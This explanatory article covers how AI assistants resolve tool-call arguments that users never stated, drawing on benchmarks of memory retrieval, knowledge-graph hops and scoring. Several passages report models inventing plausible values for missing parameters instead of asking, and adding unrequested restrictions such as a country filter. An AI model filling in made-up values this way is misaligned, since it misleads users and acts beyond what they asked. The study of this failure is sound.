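# How AI assistants fill in tool-call values the user never stated, and how they get them wrong

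## What a tool call needs and what users leave out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one short fragment (a *token*) at a time. Developers connect the model to outside software that can place a call, search a database or send money. The model uses this software by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that tells the software what to do. The software needs exact values, such as a phone number or a date, but people say "next week" or "the usual" and expect the assistant to work out the rest.

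Most research on tool use examines which tool a model should pick and in what order it should call several tools. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Getting the Parameters Right* that far less research has examined the values inside the call, although one wrong value is enough to ruin an otherwise perfect call.

### From a request to a call

A developer describes each tool in a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the tool's *parameters* (its named slots), their types, and which of them the tool requires. The value that goes into a parameter is an *argument*. Schemas and calls usually take the form of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A simple phone tool could have this schema:

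```json
{
  "name": "call_phone",
  "description": "Dials a number on the user's phone.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "phone_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number with country code, e.g. +442079460000"
      }
    },
    "required": ["phone_number"]
  }
}
```

and a call to it would look like this:

```json
{"name": "call_phone", "arguments": {"phone_number": "+442079460123"}}
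```

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide for developers describes a tool call in five steps. The application sends the model the user's message and the tool schemas, and the model answers with a call. The application, not the model, then runs the code, using the arguments from that call. It sends the result back to the model, which writes a reply or makes another call.

The model receives the schema as text. OpenAI inserts it into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's words, and Anthropic's *Define tools* page describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The model reads the user's sentence along with the line about `phone_number`, then writes the argument token by token, each one likely given what came before. It can copy the number if it appears in that text, but otherwise it can still write one with the right country code and number of digits, which looks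 exactly like a copied number.

### The restaurant my mom likes

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FamilyTool*, a test built around the relatives and tastes of an invented family, give an example that will serve throughout: "Can you call the restaurant my mom likes?" The call has a single parameter, and the request contains nothing that could go into it. The phone number is an *unstated argument*, one that the call needs and the user's request does not give. Working out the right value is *resolution*, and here it takes four facts:

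1. Who is speaking. The family in FamilyTool includes Bob, his parents Jack and Alice, and, in a larger version, his grandparents. "My mom" means Alice if Bob says it and Bob's grandmother if Alice does.
2. Who that person's mother is.
3. Which restaurant she prefers.
4. What the restaurant's number is.

A *hop* is a step along a relation between stored facts, such as from user to mother or from mother to restaurant. Errors carry forward from one hop to the next, so an assistant that mistakes Alice for Bob at the start can do everything else correctly and still phone the wrong place.

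Wang and colleagues argue that users would rather have one direct call than talk the matter through with the assistant. This is fair as long as the assistant has the facts on record and can use them, but in their tests accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops grew.

OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. If the user has just picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no `order_id` parameter, and the application's code should pass the ID instead. The application can also supply the user's identity on a personal phone, because the login establishes it, but it is harder to tell who is talking to a smart speaker in a family kitchen.

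### Where values come from

The phone number is hard to resolve for different reasons than a date or a seat preference, so it helps to sort arguments by where their values come from. The examples below are invented, except for the restaurant.

| Source of the value | Request | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The request itself | "Call +44 20 7946 0123" | `phone_number`, copied |
| The request, after conversion | "Remind me a week from today", on 5 December 2026 | `date`: 2026-12-12 |
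| An earlier record | "Send it to my new address", which the user gave last month | `address`, from saved conversations |
| A chain of relations | "Call the restaurant my mom likes" | `restaurant`, by way of user and mother |
| Another tool | "Cancel my dentist appointment" | `appointment_id`, from a calendar search |
| Past behaviour | "Find me a hotel in Lisbon", from someone who took the cheapest room on six trips | `price_range`: budget |
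| The schema's default | "What's the weather in Leeds?" | `days`: 1, because the schema sets it |
| Nowhere | "Pay Sam what I owe him", with no record of the debt | `amount`: no value until the user gives one |

The rows call for different remedies. Better memory won't help with a debt that nobody wrote down, and asking the user for an appointment ID won't help because the user has never seen it. A single argument can also involve several rows. Finding the restaurant's number requires a stored preference, a family relation and then, most likely, a directory search. Conversion can also be combined with a lookup. In one instance from ParamBench, Yu and colleagues' test of cloud-network calls, the model must convert 03:00 in Beijing to 19:00 UTC on the previous day and take the database name from an earlier tool's output.

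Researchers have drawn up similar lists, mostly shorter. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts values by where matching text appears: in the part of the conversation that a checking model can see, only in the full history, in the history in another format, or as a default in the schema. Any other value counts as having no source. The paper's example from the full history is a vehicle ID that appears 2,946 characters into an 8,560-character car-rental search result. Its example of a default is the "high" quality setting that an image tool uses when the user asks only for a picture of a man in a red dress. For personal requests, text matching has an important limitation because it can't distinguish a sound inference based on someone's habits from a pure invention. Neither matches any text, so both count as having no source.

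Two other projects make the model label the source of each value. *SAP* (2026), a method for producing training data, has the model tag each argument as it fills it. The tag shows whether the value came from the starting state, an earlier tool's output, or an earlier user message, was newly created, or is a fallback for a source that turned out to be unavailable. *ToolLIFT* (2026) uses only two labels, a direct value or a reference to an earlier tool's output. The paper's reason is that a model drawing on both its training and a growing conversation may mix up its sources or make values up.

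### Right form, wrong value

Tool calls fail in other ways as well, and most error counts lump them together. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates seven kinds of error. The model can make too few calls, repeat the same call, or invent a tool that is not on the list. It can also produce output in the wrong format, invent a parameter name, or give a value of the wrong type, such as the text "True" where the tool expects a true/false value. The seventh kind is an incorrect argument value. For example, when a user asked for jokes about food, GPT-3.5 called the right tool in the right format but set the category to "workplace".

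The test environment that Kokane and colleagues built shows why this last kind is hard to check. Before running a call, it checks the format, tool name, parameter names and types, and returns feedback on what to fix. The workplace jokes pass all these checks. A call with the right form and a wrong value is a *schema-valid error*. Unstated arguments can easily lead to these errors because the model has to supply a value and the schema limits only its form.

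Among strong models, nearly all failed calls may have valid form but wrong values. In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in all but 2.1% of failed calls; the remainder broke the schema. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often calls fail. The 2.1% also depends on the setting. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 got only 5.7% of calls right on an adapted version of a standard test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), when given no examples of the expected output, because software could not parse what it wrote. With three examples, it reached 61.6%. Small open models without further training often failed to produce a well-formed set of arguments at all. The 2.1% is best read as describing capable models that already follow the required format.

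The usual fix for malformed tool calls is *constrained decoding*. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A constrained decoder sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, and the model picks from the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer schema guarantees of this kind as "strict mode", and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* page recommends it when a model invents parameters or uses the wrong types.

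The decoder keeps the output within the schema, but the schema has no information about which restaurant the mother likes. Once the model has written `"phone_number": "`, the schema permits any string. The numbers for her favourite restaurant, a different restaurant and a stranger's mobile are all strings, so the decoder removes none of them, and the model chooses using its own probabilities, as it would without the decoder. If the schema lists the allowed values, the decoder can narrow the choice. With "celsius" and "fahrenheit" as the only options, it rules out "kelvin" but doesn't choose between the other two.

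In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama and Mistral models already produced valid format on every BFCL call, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5, which is consistent with the decoder fixing the format of calls whose content was already correct.

Studies disagree on whether the constraint can do harm. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write calendar entries, first with the format only requested in the prompt and then with the schema enforced. All the output was valid in both cases, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement. Every failure included a wrong duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes. *Constrained Decoding*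 (2026) gives a proof that enforcement does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and reports experiments in which enforcement matched or beat free generation. These results are hard to reconcile, since Ray kept the required object the same. Ray's models had at most 3 billion parameters (here meaning the numbers inside the model), so the loss may not carry over to the large models behind commercial assistants.

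*Constrained Decoding* also reports gains of up to 17.4% from a different kind of constraint, which masks answers that the structure of the task rules out. An assistant could similarly allow only the user's four saved restaurants as values, which would prevent a call to an invented fifth one. But the application would then have partly resolved the value before the model starts, and the mask would only enforce the result.

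OpenAI's strict mode requires every field in a schema to be marked as required, so a developer who wants an optional field must allow the value `null`, meaning empty. If the schema for `phone_number` allows only a string, a model that has started the call must write some string, even if the user never gave a number. To avoid making one up, the model has to ask the user or look the number up before starting the call.

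### What models do when a value is missing

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how arguments go wrong. Three annotators read runs of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use, and sorted the failures until they agreed almost perfectly, ending up with five categories.

A *hallucination name* error is a parameter the model invented. In one case, a user wanted page 5 of a message board and the model wrote `page_size`, which the tool does not have. This error does not involve unstated values. A *specification mismatch* is a value that breaks the tool's documented rules. It involves unstated arguments only when the model has to convert what the user said, as when the user says "Australia" and the tool requires an abbreviation.

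The other three are more directly relevant. *Redundant information* means the model adds a restriction the user never mentioned. For example, a project manager asked for jobs in the tech industry without naming a country, and the model limited the search to the United States. Such a restriction is by definition an unstated argument, and the model should have left it out. *Missing information* means the call lacks something the task needs. *Task deviation* means a value differs from what the user wanted, typically a wrong region, time or ID. Both of these errors can affect values the user stated clearly. In the paper's example of missing information, the user asks about the likely gender of an Alex from the United States, and the model passes on the name without the country.

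To see what happens when a user leaves something out, Xiong and colleagues deleted either the first or the last value from the request in 600 runs for each of four models. Task deviation then appeared in 42% to 59% of runs, depending on the model, and missing information in only 3% to 10%. When they kept the values and added distracting material instead, task deviation appeared in 4% to 21% of runs.

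Part of that jump is built into the method. The scoring compares each run with the original one, so a model that has lost the value can hardly avoid a mismatch if it makes the call at all. The split between the two categories is more informative. When a value was removed, the models rarely left the slot empty and instead put something else in it. Encouragingly, they sometimes recovered the right value, either because the rest of the sentence still implied it, as when a request for "Japanese language (ja)" lost its "ja", or because they found another tool that could supply the missing fact and called that first.

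The four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus) are now old, and the experiment used single requests with no further conversation, but other research has found the same habit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how AI agents fail, cites a study in which models given ambiguous requests tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking. The study attributed this to training that rewards predicting the next token. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Define tools* page still warned that the smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters", and recommended the large Opus model for ambiguous requests because it "seeks clarification when needed".

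### Scoring a call

This research often uses two measures, which can make the same model look very different. Suppose the correct call to a booking tool has four arguments: the restaurant Rosa's, 12 December 2026, 19:30, and a party of four. The model gets the first three right but enters a party of two.

*Exact match* is the share of calls in which every argument is right. This call has an error, so it scores 0, the same as a call with four wrong values.

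*Field-level F1* gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's arguments that are right, with recall, the share of the correct arguments that the model supplied:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here three of the model's four arguments are right, so precision is 3/4. The model supplied three of the four correct arguments, so recall is also 3/4, and F1 is 0.75. If the model had added a needless fifth argument, precision would drop to 3/5 and F1 to 0.67. If it had left out the party size, precision would be 3/3, recall would stay at 3/4, and F1 would rise to 0.86. F1 therefore scores a missing argument higher than a wrong one. That seems right for a required argument, because software will normally reject a booking with no party size but accept one for two people even if that number is wrong.

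The gap between the measures grows with the number of arguments. If each of four arguments is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of calls. Gaps in real results can be this large or larger. On their version of BFCL, Yu and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.7, a model since superseded, at 53.5% exact match and 83.1% F1 with no examples to follow. The lower figure is closer to the experience of someone who asks an assistant to make a phone call, because a partly wrong number won't reach the right person.

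Exact match can be too harsh when several values would do, so Yu and colleagues accept any of the listed answers where a test provides more than one. Other scores are too lenient. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) gives a function call half its marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so a function call that dials the wrong phone number can still get full marks.

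## Finding a fact the user gave earlier

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant in November, "We finally got the keys to 14 Elm Street." In December she orders a lamp and says, "Send it to my new address." The delivery tool requires an `address`, and she has already given it, so this should be one of the easier unstated arguments to resolve. It can still take five steps:

1. Save the fact. The assistant has to record the address in November, before anyone knows that a delivery will need it.
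2. Form a search query. The December request doesn't mention Elm Street, so the assistant has to work out what to look for.
3. Retrieve. The search returns a handful of records out of what may be thousands.
4. Select. Nadia's old address and her email address may come back too.
5. Copy. The house number, street and postcode have to go into the call without a single wrong character.

An assistant can skip the search if the fact is in a short user profile included in every prompt. If the November conversation is still in the prompt, the assistant can skip both saving the fact and searching for it.

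### A profile in the prompt

*Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the profile arrangement with PTBench, a set of 1,083 requests from 80 invented users. The requests cover shopping, takeaway food, entertainment, work and travel. Each prompt contains the user's basic details, a history of past actions (such as buying imported wines) and descriptions of the available platforms and tools. In one example, a user asks to register an account with "my username, password and email address", and the profile contains all three. That prompt also includes a statement that the profile has everything necessary and an instruction not to ask for more.

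GPT-4-turbo got 81% of values right when they were in the request and 68% when they were in the profile. Every model tested did worse on values from the profile. GPT-4-turbo completed only 18% of whole tasks, but that figure overstates the trouble with personal details, because a task also requires choosing the platform the user would prefer. GPT-4-turbo chose the right platform 55% of the time and filled in the call's values correctly in 35% of tasks. If those two successes were independent, both would happen in about 19% of tasks, close to the actual 18%.

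The researchers also trained a small model on similar data, with and without parts of the profile. Removing the basic details cut its whole-task score from 27% to 16%, while removing the history cut it only to 25%. The drop from removing the basic details was mostly among new users. Without those details, the model still scored 24% for people whose other requests had appeared in training, compared with 10% for new users, which suggests that it had partly memorised the people it was trained on.

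A profile can also contain rules. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) introduced NLSI, a dataset in which users leave *standing instructions* such as "If I ask for restaurants, my default location is San Leandro." The model first selects the instructions that are relevant to a request, then turns the request and those instructions into calls. In one case the user says, "I'm hungry, find something not too fancy please." The model has to interpret "not too fancy" as a cheap price range, then apply another instruction to look for Persian food when the restaurant should be cheap. The correct call has "Persian" as its cuisine, even though the user mentioned no cuisine in the request.

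*TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025) gave models only the relevant instructions, so they could not fail by selecting the wrong ones. GPT-4o still got just 56% of requests entirely right, although its field-level F1 was 87%. Across the models, common errors included arguments nobody had asked for, dates and times in the wrong format, and parameter names borrowed from a similar tool, such as `city` where the travel tool has `location`. To reduce these errors, *TAPS* has a model label each instruction before using it, for example marking "New York" as the city for event searches. Using the labels only for answers with low model confidence raised GPT-4o to 59% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 42% to 51%. True performance is probably a little better, because NLSI contains some errors and its scoring compares the text of calls, so two calls with the same effect can count as different.

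All these models are now old. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of long-term memory with newer models, has the closest recent result. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 96% of questions correctly when given exactly the memories each question depended on. But the models were answering questions, not making tool calls, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached 91%, so the high score doesn't show that newer models have become better at filling in calls from a profile.

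### A conversation that is still in the prompt

People also leave out values because they mentioned them a few messages ago. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, modelled their test, WildToolBench, on logs of real users. (This is a different team from the one behind ParamBench.) It has 256 dialogues of four tasks each, and hides information in three ways:

- *Partial information*: the user gives some of the values, and the rest are in earlier messages.
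- *Coreference*: the user refers to something with a pronoun, or leaves the subject out.
- *Long-range dependency*: the missing value is more than two turns back.

Long-range dependency tasks were the hardest. None of the 57 models got more than half of them right, and most of the plotted scores fell between 30% and 45%.

WildToolBench is better known for finding that the best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed all four tasks in only 14.5% of dialogues. But the model got 61% of individual tasks right, and if tasks were independent, it would complete all four about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Wrong or invented values made up only about 17% of its errors, while refusals, needless calls and wrong tools accounted for many more. The 14.5% figure therefore mostly reflects tool use in general, and the long-range score is the better guide to how well models handle unstated arguments.

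Newer models still perform worse later in a conversation. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), each dialogue opens with a deliberately incomplete request and has two follow-ups that depend on earlier turns. The best of nine models resolved 69.6% of requests but only 39.8% of full dialogues, and every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request.

*ToolHaystack* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer conversations, averaging 32 turns, in which the session containing the needed fact is mixed in with sessions about other tasks. GPT-4o got 83% of calls right in short conversations that used the same target tools, and 36% in the long ones. The best model, GPT-4.5-Preview, got 42% right in the long ones.

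It would be easy to conclude that models forget, but these averages combine three different situations. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

| What the model has to do | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 63% | 50% |
| Use the latest version after the user changed plans | 32% | 29% |
| Notice that the user never gave the value | 22% | 20% |

GPT-4o failed to find some facts the user had given earlier, but it had more trouble with facts that had changed and with facts the user had never given. In one example of a fact never given, a user asks for a search of internet domains and says, "let's go with the page number we talked about last time", though they had never talked about one. GPT-4o-mini filled in page 3, apparently at random, and DeepSeek-V3 filled in page 1, the tool's default. In the easier version of this situation, more than three quarters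 of the commercial models' errors were values that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

When Kwak and colleagues increased the number of unrelated sessions from 1 to 20, GPT-4.5-Preview's score fell from 56% to 32%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before the call raised its score from 50% to 69% when the call depended on several facts, but lowered it from 63% to 58% when the call depended on one.

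### Writing a memory that still makes sense later

When a conversation becomes too long to keep in the prompt, or the user starts a new one, the assistant needs a *memory store*, a collection of saved records that it can search.

Nadia's own sentence, "We finally got the keys to 14 Elm Street", makes a poor record because it doesn't identify "we", has no date, and doesn't include the word "address" or "home". Similarly, anyone in the conversation would have understood "she loved that place", but the sentence is useless six months later. The assistant should work out who "she" is and which place she loved when it saves the record, because the surrounding messages are still available then.

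Designers of recent memory systems therefore give the model that writes the records strict rules. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) bans pronouns and asks for "Melanie likes art" instead of "the user likes art". *Uni-Mem* (2026) requires each record to cover a single event, preference, decision or relationship, and to replace relative dates with real ones. If someone says on 11 May 2022 that something happened "on Monday", the record should say 9 May 2022. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) has the model look for the detail that separates a fact from similar ones, such as an exact name, a colour or an amount. This matters for tool calls because a record like "Nadia moved house" is true but contains no value for `address`.

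Systems often process a long conversation in pieces, so "she" in one piece may refer to someone named in the piece before. To resolve such references, *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) passes a running list of names and aliases from one piece to the next. It also links each record to the messages it came from.

Such links are valuable because rewriting can introduce mistakes. Nadia said only that she had the keys to 14 Elm Street, which might be a shop. Recording her message as "Nadia's new home address is 14 Elm Street" would make it easier to find, but if that guess is wrong, every later search will return a false record stated as fact. *DimMem* (2026) tells the model not to add unsupported information and not to turn a one-time event into a lasting trait. A record that strictly follows this rule, however, won't include the words "home address" and will be harder to find. Keeping the original message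 alongside the rewritten one at least allows a check before the assistant sends anything.

Rules don't help with facts that the model never saves. Tao and colleagues compared the facts that models saved from a conversation against those that human reviewers had approved as worth keeping. Commercial models saved 18% of the approved facts on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saved 24%. Many of the missing facts may never matter, since GPT-5.6-Sol saved only 13% and could still answer 70% of the study's questions from its own records. But nobody can tell in advance which facts a later request will need.

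Models were also poor at removing outdated facts. Even when they started from correct earlier records, none scored much above 41% F1 at choosing which to delete. An assistant with this weakness could easily keep both of Nadia's addresses with no clear sign of which is current.

### Searching for a fact the request doesn't name

The oldest way to search a memory store is to match words. "Send it to my new address" and "We finally got the keys to 14 Elm Street" share only the word "to", so a keyword search based on the first is unlikely to find the second.

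Most memory systems therefore use *similarity search*. A separate model, called an embedding model, converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The system compares the request's vector *q* with each record's vector *m* by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, m) = q · m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

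A score near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated. The system returns the *k* records with the highest scores. This handles synonyms well, so a search for "flat" can find "apartment". But the score measures how much a record resembles the request, not how much the request depends on the record. "I changed my email address last week" resembles Nadia's request more than the sentence about the keys does, and could easily rank above it.

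One remedy is to rewrite the request before searching. *Context Tuning for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Anantha, Bethi and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, tested this on invented phone-assistant requests that left out necessary context. Plain similarity search placed 27% of the relevant items in its top ten. When GPT-4 first expanded the request by reasoning about what it might involve, the figure rose to 94%. A small ranking model that also used a person's habits, such as how often and when they used an item, reached 99%.

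The size of that improvement calls for some caution because each invented person had only about 32 stored items. If each search covered one person's items, ten picked at random would have included about 31% of the relevant ones, so plain search would have done no better than chance. Finding the right item among thousands is also much harder.

Expansion also works only if the model can guess what kind of fact to look for. *Towards Root Memory* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the model can't. In its example, a user asks about getting a fish tank. A search based on the request finds that the user likes fish tanks but misses that they have a cat, which appears in a record about something else. The cat should determine the recommendation, because it could get at the fish in an open-top tank.

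The IMLogic test has 2,216 questions, drawing on about 15,000 memories, in which one memory resembles the question and another decides the answer. The average similarity to the question was about 0.44 for the lookalike and 0.21 for the decisive memory. With a common embedding model, the top 30 results included the lookalike 83% of the time and the decisive memory 27%.

GPT-5.1 then chose among four possible replies. When the search had missed the decisive memory, it was right 23% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When the search had found it, accuracy was 64%. The lookalike lowered accuracy even in those cases, from 75% when the search returned only the decisive memory to 61% when it returned both. Rewriting the question and re-sorting the results brought overall accuracy to only 43%. Accuracy was much higher with the entire memory store in the prompt, at 70% for GPT-5.1 and 76%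 for Qwen3-Max.

Ding and colleagues wrote their questions to cause this failure, so their figures measure how much harm it does, not how often it happens. In their test, the model also picks a reply instead of filling in a tool call. Requests that mention "my new address" should be easier, because the phrase at least indicates what kind of fact to look for. Their questions are more like requests in which the user forgets to mention a constraint, such as a night shift that makes a morning delivery useless.

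The paper's remedy, RootMem, draws some inferences before a question arrives. A model reads the memories and writes rules with supporting evidence. For instance, from one record about a user's studio and another about the cat that sits in it, the model derives a rule to consider the cat's safety whenever a request concerns the studio. When a question arrives, another model picks the rules that apply. This raised accuracy from 43% to 55%, still well below the accuracy achieved by reading everything.

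### From old conversations to a finished call

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every step from old conversations to a tool call. Its 2,029 sessions, of about a dozen turns each, mixed dialogues about tool use with ordinary chat that served as noise. A model extracted facts from the sessions, put them in order and removed contradictions. For example, it kept one user's change from vegetarian to vegan but removed an earlier statement that the user liked fish.

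The researchers then chose a tool, filled in its arguments from the saved facts, and had a model write a request that left those values out. Such a request can still give away the answer, so they filtered the requests twice. Software first rejected any request that repeated a value, such as "Help me book a flight to Seattle." Another model then tried to reconstruct the call from the request and the tool's description, without seeing the memories, and the researchers discarded every request for which it succeeded. This removed a request for somewhere that serves pasta and pizza, since anyone can guess that the cuisine is Italian, but kept "Find a flight that fits the budget I mentioned earlier." The final set has 400 tasks, and experts who checked a sample of 200 agreed that 91.3% needed memory.

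Field-level F1 was 10.0 without retrieval. The best standard retriever, which combined keyword and similarity search and returned five records, raised it to 30.7. In an *oracle condition*, the model received exactly the facts it needed, so retrieval could not fail, and F1 rose to 53.8.

A separate comparison tested seven memory systems, all running on Qwen2.5 models. With the largest model, a system called A-Mem scored highest at 35.9, but a plain searchable store came close at 35.3. The lowest score was 22.4. Average F1 rose from 20.4 with 7 billion parameters to 28.9 with 72 billion, and most of that gain came by 32 billion.

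The paper also reports "tool accuracy" of 87% to 97%, which is probably the share of calls that use the right tool. Its text defines the measure as the right tool with every argument matching, but that can't be correct, because exact match elsewhere in the paper never exceeds 18.25%.

Shen and colleagues sort the failures into five types. In Nadia's case they might look like this:

| Failure type | What happens to the lamp |
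|---|---|
| Retrieval miss | The search doesn't return the record of the new address |
| Retrieved but unused | The search returns it, but the model enters the old address anyway |
| Hallucinated default | Nadia never chose a delivery speed, and the model writes "express" although the tool's default is "standard" |
| Lossless retention failure | The postcode loses a character on its way into the call |
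| Tool selection error | The model calls a tool that tracks parcels |

Failing to retrieve the fact was the most common failure, even for the strongest systems. But as systems got better at finding facts, more of their failures came from not using facts they had found.

Models were most likely to get a value wrong when the user had never given it and the right answer was the default in the tool's schema. They often failed to notice that the user had stated no preference and invented a plausible one, sometimes prompted by unrelated material in the history. But the 72-billion-parameter model had little extra trouble when it had to convert a value, such as "upcoming week" to seven days.

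Accuracy also dropped sharply for web addresses, postal addresses and other long or structured values, which were cut short or had characters changed. A developer can avoid some of these errors by having the model choose a saved record and letting ordinary code copy the value into the call.

Most systems also did best when the earliest relevant fact was in the first or last quarter of the history, and worst when it was in the second quarter. A-Mem's score fell from about 36 to about 25 in the second quarter, while the plain store's score stayed above 30 in every quarter. This fits earlier findings that language models tend to miss material in the middle of long texts.

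In ToolHaystack, Kwak and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Commercial models scored 94% when the fact was in the session just before the request, and 42%, 61%, 75%, 44% and 56% with one, two, three, four and five sessions in between. These percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so there may have been only a few dozen trials at each distance. The advantage of very recent facts looks real, but the differences among the other five scores could be noise.

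### How much would better retrieval help?

Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because perfect retrieval raises F1 by 23 points. But F1 is then still 46 points short of a perfect score, so perfect retrieval removes only a third of the shortfall. Not all of the remaining 46 points are lost by filling in values wrongly. Even with perfect retrieval, the model chose the wrong tool about 12% of the time. Experts also approved only 87% of the decisions the researchers' software made when settling contradictions, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

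Retrieval misses were the largest group of failures, which seems to support the researchers' view. However, some of those calls might have failed even if the search had found the missing fact, because a model with the right address in its prompt can still ignore it, get the postcode wrong or invent a delivery speed.

Two other studies allow the same comparison:

| Study | What the model produces | Score when the system finds the facts | Score when researchers supply them | Share of the shortfall removed |
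|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Tool calls (F1) | 30.7 | 53.8 | 33% |
| Anantha and colleagues, OpenLLaMA 7B | Tool calls (exact match) | 67.3 | 72.8 | 17% |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol | Answers to questions | 70.4 | 96.3 | 87% |

Once the model has the right facts, nearly all of the shortfall on questions disappears, but most of the shortfall on tool calls remains. Part of this difference could be because the last row uses the newest model. But the model's age probably isn't the main reason, since GPT-4o-mini went from 47% to 91% on the same questions, removing 83% of its shortfall.

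The task itself is a likelier explanation. Answering "Where does Nadia live now?" takes a single fact, and any wording will do. A delivery call needs the address in the tool's format, along with a delivery speed and perhaps a phone number, and some of those values were never in memory. Giving a current frontier model the right memories and scoring its calls would distinguish between the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, a developer whose assistant fills in the wrong address should check whether the right one was already in the prompt before trying to improve the search.

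## Following relations between people, places and preferences

To handle Bob's request, "Can you call the restaurant my mom likes?", the assistant needs several stored facts, rather than the one it needed for Nadia's lamp. Each fact determines what it has to look up next.

A *knowledge graph* suits facts like these. It stores each fact as a link between two things and gives the relation a name. Bob's request could use this part of a graph:

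```
Bob    --mother-->                Alice
Alice  --preferred_restaurant-->  Rosa's
Rosa's --phone_number-->          +442079460123
```

The assistant starts at Bob and follows the links in order. It can take a wrong turn in at least four ways:

| Wrong turn | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong person | The assistant takes the speaker for Alice, follows `mother` to Bob's grandmother and calls her favourite restaurant |
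| Wrong relation name | It looks for a link named `mom`, which the graph doesn't have, and finds nothing |
| Outdated preference | It follows an old link to Luigi's, which Alice went off last year |
| Two equally good candidates | Alice likes Rosa's for lunch with friends and the Golden Dragon for family dinners, and Bob hasn't said what the occasion is |

A missing link at least shows that something is wrong. The other three can all end in a valid call to a real restaurant.

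### How FamilyTool works

Wang and colleagues built FamilyTool starting with Bob and his parents. GPT-4o read the documentation of existing tools and proposed preferences, such as a favourite pizza topping, that could fill the tools' parameters. It then wrote requests, each labelled with its speaker, and the correct call for each request. GPT-4o and human reviewers checked the results.

The base set has 483 requests and a graph of 147 links. Of the requests, 106 need one hop and 361 need two. The extended set adds Bob's four grandparents and his teacher to the graph, which brings it to 480 links. The extended set has 455 requests, and 387 of them need three hops.

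The test is simpler than Bob's real request because the label identifies the speaker and the path stops at the preferred restaurant, so the model never has to look up a phone number. The requests with the most hops are also easier than their hop counts suggest. In the paper's four-hop example, Bob wants a train from his father's favourite spot to his mother's. That request consists of two separate two-hop chains, and the six-hop example consists of two three-hop chains.

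The researchers' pipeline, KGETool, has two stages. In the first, the model reads the request and a list of the relation names in the graph, then writes a search such as `KG.search(Start=Bob, Path=[mother, preferred_restaurant])`. Software follows that path and returns the links it finds. In the second, a model receives the request, those links and a set of candidate tools, and writes the tool call. Neither stage involves training on the family's graph, because a real family's graph would change whenever someone made a friend or found a new favourite food.

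Models often write relation names that the graph doesn't have. If a user mentions "my child", the model may search for `child` when the graph has `son`. On the base set, only 51% of the paths that Qwen2.5-7B wrote were free of invented relations, compared with 93% for DeepSeek-V3. KGETool offers two general repairs, because adding `child` to the graph would fix only that case.

When the model invents a relation, *greedy search* returns every link from the last point the search reached. For example, if the model gets as far as Alice and then invents `favourite_eatery`, greedy search returns all of Alice's links, including the one to Rosa's. If a path contains *j* invented relations, at points with n₁, n₂, …, nⱼ outgoing links, the search can return up to n₁ × n₂ × … × nⱼ paths.

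*Relation retrieval* uses an embedding model to replace each invented relation name with the *k* real names closest to it in meaning. A path with *j* invented names therefore has *kʲ* candidates, or nine when *j* = 2 and *k* = 3. The software then drops any candidate path that doesn't exist in the graph.

Greedy search found the right value more often than relation retrieval. With DeepSeek-V3 on the base set, the rates were 76% and 66% of requests. But this graph suits greedy search, because most paths have only two hops. Once the search reaches Alice, returning everything about her will include her restaurant. The extra links it returns also create noise. DeepSeek-V3 wrote better calls with relation retrieval, at 37.3% exact match against 30.4%, although most other models did better with greedy search.

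The results below use greedy search. "Correct links" means that the researchers supplied exactly the right path, which is an oracle condition.

| Exact match (%) | Base set, correct links | Base set, extracted links | Extended set, correct links | Extended set, extracted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 40.4 | 55.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.6 | 36.0 | 56.9 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 | 28.8 | 53.0 | 16.7 |
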